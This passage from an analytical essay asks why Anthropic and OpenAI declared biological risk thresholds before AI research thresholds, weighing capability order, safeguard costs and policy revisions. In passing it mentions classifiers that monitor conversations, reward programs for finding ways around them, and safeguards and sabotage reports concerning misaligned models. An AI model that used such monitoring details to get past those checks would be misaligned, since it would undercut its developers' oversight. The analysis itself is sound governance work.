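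The measure covers only software and similar work, and mostly tasks whose answers a computer can check. The conversion therefore shows how much better models became at software between the two declarations. It doesn't show that the AI research threshold was five doublings above the biological one, because the biological threshold concerns help for a beginner, which can't easily be expressed in hours of work.

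The height of the thresholds also doesn't explain all of the delay. If Anthropic had handled doubt about AI research as it handled doubt about biology, it would probably have declared the AI research level six to nine months after Opus 4. That is 1.7 to 2.5 doublings of the time horizon, or roughly a three- to sixfold increase. On this rough estimate, the remaining doublings passed while Anthropic waited for stronger evidence or changed its threshold.

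Time horizons may also exaggerate progress in real research. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI found in November 2026 that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. This means that agents at OpenAI could finish tasks of no more than a few hours half the time, which is about what METR had measured for GPT-5 on METR's own tasks in August 2025. The agents' performance also varied by type of work. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

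*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google observed. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, as large as the gap between the declarations. Naam used horizons converted from a general index of AI ability, which may explain some of the difference. Companies also give their agents messier tasks than METR does, with goals that aren't fully written down.

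This gives the capability-order explanation some support. An AI research threshold that depends on judgment could have been far away in 2025 even as models improved quickly at programming. Epoch AI cautioned that the recent acceleration might not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. But the same caution applies to biology, where experiments are slow and a novice can't easily tell good advice from bad. If judgment held models back in AI research, it should also have held them back in expert-level biology. Astra's scores suggest that models were held back there, though they don't show why.

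### The matched comparisons

The confidence ratings below refer to the order of the abilities themselves, except where the table mentions dates.

| Comparison | Which field came first | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Help for beginners with work on a computer | Biology and AI research at about the same time, by mid-2025 | Low |
| Help for beginners, including laboratory work | AI research | Low to moderate |
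| Effects on people in the 2025 randomized trials | No clear order | Moderate |
| Skilled work on well-defined expert problems | AI research | Moderate |
| Original work at the level of a top expert | Neither field had reached it on the tests of late 2026 | Moderate |
| A professional's whole job | AI research closer, but not there | Moderate |
| Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement | Cybersecurity | High for the dates, low for the abilities |

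## Whether the cost of declaring explains the order

Declaring a risk level commits a company to safeguards, some of them expensive. Developers may have declared biological levels first because they could afford the safeguards, and put off AI research levels because those safeguards would have cost more. On this incentive explanation, a company is less cautious (has a smaller k in the rule for declaration dates) in the field where declaring costs more.

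### What each declaration required

Anthropic's biological declaration took considerable resources. The company runs classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations with Opus 4 and block dangerous biological material in real time. Anthropic expected them to need moderate extra computing power and to block some legitimate questions. It also offers rewards to people who find ways around the classifiers, and vets organizations that need exemptions for their research. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls as well. Two people must approve any access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. In its policy, Anthropic estimated that this level of security would occupy 5–10% of its employees.

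OpenAI took similar steps for ChatGPT agent. Teran reports in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up automated monitoring of conversations about biology, and employed reviewers who can suspend accounts. OpenAI had concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of questions, which would give reviewers time to notice.

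The table compares these requirements with those for other thresholds. The last column lists what a company still had to add after its first biological declaration.

| Threshold | Required safeguards | Still to add |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | ASL-3 protections against misuse, ASL-3 security | Nothing |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 security, a written case about misaligned models | The written case |
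| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | ASL-4 protections against misuse and ASL-4 security (expected) | Both |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | At least ASL-4 security, a written case (expected) | Both |
| OpenAI, High in biology | High security controls, safeguards against misuse | Nothing |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use | Misuse safeguards for hacking, misalignment safeguards |
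| OpenAI, High in self-improvement | High security controls | Nothing |
| OpenAI, Critical in any field | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The halt |

The most burdensome safeguard for AI research would probably be a limit on how a company uses its own models, because it would slow the company's research. Neither AI R&D-4 nor OpenAI's High level for self-improvement explicitly required one. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 recommends that developers with automated research restrict what their employees, including the chief executive, can do with the models. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations on its own.

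### At OpenAI, the cheapest declaration came last

OpenAI's requirements are the best evidence against the incentive explanation. From July 2025 its leading models already needed High security controls because of biology, and OpenAI required nothing further for High in self-improvement. Its framework also suggests a report on safeguards against misalignment for models that can work for long periods without direction, but it suggests the same report for any model rated High in any field.

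OpenAI declared biology first, cybersecurity seven months later and self-improvement nine months after that. If it had declared the least burdensome levels first, self-improvement would have come before biology, and cybersecurity last. In September 2026 it also declared Critical in cybersecurity, a level at which its 2025 framework called for a halt. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and could have changed the requirements by then, but the 2025 requirements applied when it decided not to declare self-improvement for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

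A declaration can also have drawbacks that a framework doesn't list. An early declaration of High in self-improvement would have given people reason to ask whether OpenAI had made the progress on safety and security it had promised by then. It would also have suggested that Critical might be near, and a halt at that level would stop the company's main business. Investors and regulators might have reacted to that prospect even though High itself required little.

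These drawbacks may be real, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure them, and they could explain almost any order. Declaring a biological risk level has drawbacks too, since the company is telling the public that it sells a product that might help someone make a weapon. Showing that incentives explain the order would require evidence that OpenAI expected a worse reaction to an AI research declaration, and its published documents contain none.

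### Anthropic's larger costs

The cost explanation fits Anthropic better, because AI R&D-4 required a written case about misaligned models. The company voluntarily wrote sabotage reports that covered much of the same material, so it was evidently willing to do most of the work. But if it had declared AI R&D-4 and then failed to make the required case, its policy would, on a natural reading, have obliged it to restrict the model and stop training stronger ones.

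Anthropic could therefore have avoided a declaration because of the obligation it carried, even though it accepted the work. Anthropic gave a different explanation, which also fits what it did. It said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and that it wrote a report on the model because this assessment was too subjective to rely on alone.

An earlier change to Anthropic's AI research threshold is weak evidence against the incentive explanation. Before March 2025, the threshold required at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected that models reaching it would also need protection against theft by governments. That month, Anthropic split the threshold and attached the stronger protection only to AI R&D-5. Declaring that a model could do entry-level research then required less security, but Anthropic didn't declare this for Opus 4 two months later. The evidence is weak because Opus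 4 was well below the threshold, regardless of the security required.

AI R&D-5 was much more expensive because Anthropic expected it to require security that could stop governments from stealing a model, and possibly more. Reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare them and could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, report that the company used this problem to justify replacing its policy in February 2026.

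This is strong evidence that the incentive existed, because a company gains little by inventing such a weakness in its own policy, but it doesn't show that the incentive changed any particular decision. The incentive also applied to biology, since CBRN-4 was expected to require ASL-4 security too. So the incentive could help explain why Anthropic declared neither of its highest thresholds under the old policy, but not why it declared CBRN-3 before AI R&D-4.

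Anthropic's old policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain stronger than the other developer's. A company that expected to use such a clause had less to fear from declaring an expensive threshold, although using the clause would have been embarrassing.

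### After the price fell

The February 2026 policy provides another test, because it made declaring the AI research level less demanding. It turned security against governments into a recommendation for the industry. At the threshold, Anthropic itself planned to fund ambitious security research, record and analyze all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its search for weaknesses in its safeguards, and publish reports that outsiders would review.

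If the cost of declaring had been the main obstacle, Anthropic should have made the declaration soon after this change. It took eight and a half months, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July. The delay is only weak evidence against the incentive explanation, because Anthropic had also replaced AI R&D-4 with a threshold that may have been harder to reach.

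Declaring the threshold required even less new work by the end of those months, because Anthropic had already done part of what the declaration called for. It launched its security research projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October, ahead of its own deadline of 1 January 2027, the company completed its plan to find weaknesses in its biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. It declared the threshold five weeks later.

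Anthropic may have waited until it was ready, or it may have met both the goal and the threshold that autumn because its models were improving quickly. The stock market listing could also have affected the date. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so staying silent carried a legal risk in November that it had not carried in August. Developers usually have an incentive to stay silent, and the listing gave Anthropic one to declare, but no published document says that this influenced the decision.

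The declaration brought few immediate changes that outsiders could see. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, and in the filing the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The expensive step came on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

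Anthropic's policy does not list such a pause among its plans for the automated research threshold. If the declaration led to the pause anyway, declaring cost much more than the policy suggests, and Anthropic might have had reason to delay it. The declaration and the pause were only twenty days apart, but that doesn't show they were connected. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI development must slow down enough for companies to make it safe. Amodei also writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. An executive has an obvious interest in saying so, but the pause is at least one expensive choice that the written policy did not require.

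### The dispute over ASL-4

The biological declaration might have been more burdensome for Anthropic if it had kept its 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in the newsletter Obsolete that the company's policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

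An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy defined the ASL-4 capability thresholds. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds, and that the new policy did not include them.

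Anthropic's answer is only partly convincing. It had defined the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 capability thresholds, so it could rule out a need for ASL-4 by showing that Opus 4 fell below both. But since October 2024, it had used "ASL" to mean a set of safeguards, and it had promised details of the ASL-4 safeguards only in a future policy update. By that definition, ASL-4 was still largely undefined, so nobody could work out what declaring it would require of the company.

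Another defense, from a reader of Lovely's article, was that Anthropic might not have broken the promise, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if it needed ASL-3 protections. That reading would let a company use precautionary declarations to postpone its other obligations indefinitely.

According to its changelog, Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that keeping the promise would have added unnecessary complexity. On 14 May, about a week before the release, it also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. It argued that the threats behind CBRN-3 did not warrant that protection.

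Both changes made the biological declaration cheaper. They are stronger evidence that cost shapes the policies than that it determines when a company declares, because a company facing an expensive requirement can revise it in advance and then declare on time. The dates and Anthropic's stated reasons are documented, but it is an inference that Anthropic made the changes to save money.

### Stated reasons and inferred motives

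The companies give other reasons for being especially cautious in biology. According to Anthropic's policy, a model at CBRN-3 could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and there is no clear reason to expect defenses to improve equally. OpenAI tracks only risks whose severe harm is immediate or irremediable, but it also describes runaway self-improvement as "potentially irremediable", so irreversibility alone can't justify treating the fields differently. The stronger reason is that a model at the High threshold in biology could contribute directly to an attack, while one at the High threshold in self-improvement only starts to speed up research.

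The source of the danger also matters. Outside users could misuse a model's biological knowledge, and a company can add safeguards against this before launch. Such safeguards help less with AI research, because much of the danger comes from the company's own use of the model. OpenAI's requirements follow this distinction, with protections against misuse for biology but not for self-improvement.

Anthropic also had its biological safeguards nearly ready. In October 2024, it published plans for the classifiers, monitoring and access controls that it used for Opus 4 seven months later. This documented reason is close to the incentive explanation, since a safeguard that already exists takes little work to switch on.

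The cost of safeguards can affect when a company declares a risk level, even if the company acts in good faith. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, H the harm they would prevent if the model is dangerous, and p the chance that it is. The safeguards are worth their cost when p > C/H. If H is 100 and C is 1, the cutoff is 1%, as in the earlier example. If the company has already done most of the work, C might fall to 0.1 and the cutoff to 0.1%. If the safeguards would slow all of its research, C might be 20 and the cutoff 20%. A company following this rule would take precautions early in biology and require more evidence in AI research.

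A self-interested company would set higher cutoffs, because other people would suffer most of the harm. If it counted only a tenth of H, every cutoff would be ten times higher, and a measure costing 20 would never seem worthwhile. Outsiders can't use declaration dates alone to distinguish this company from one that counts all of H, since both act sooner where safeguards cost less.

Declaring can also bring benefits. Teran praised OpenAI's biological precautions as a model for the industry. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had hoped to use important thresholds, such as one for biological weapons, to persuade other companies and governments to act. That hope could have encouraged an early biological declaration, but it would have been an equally good reason to declare an AI research threshold early. No public document shows either company withholding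 an AI research declaration to avoid its cost. Records of what their executives expected each declaration to cost, and of the evidence they had at the time, would be a much better test of the cost explanation than the dates are.
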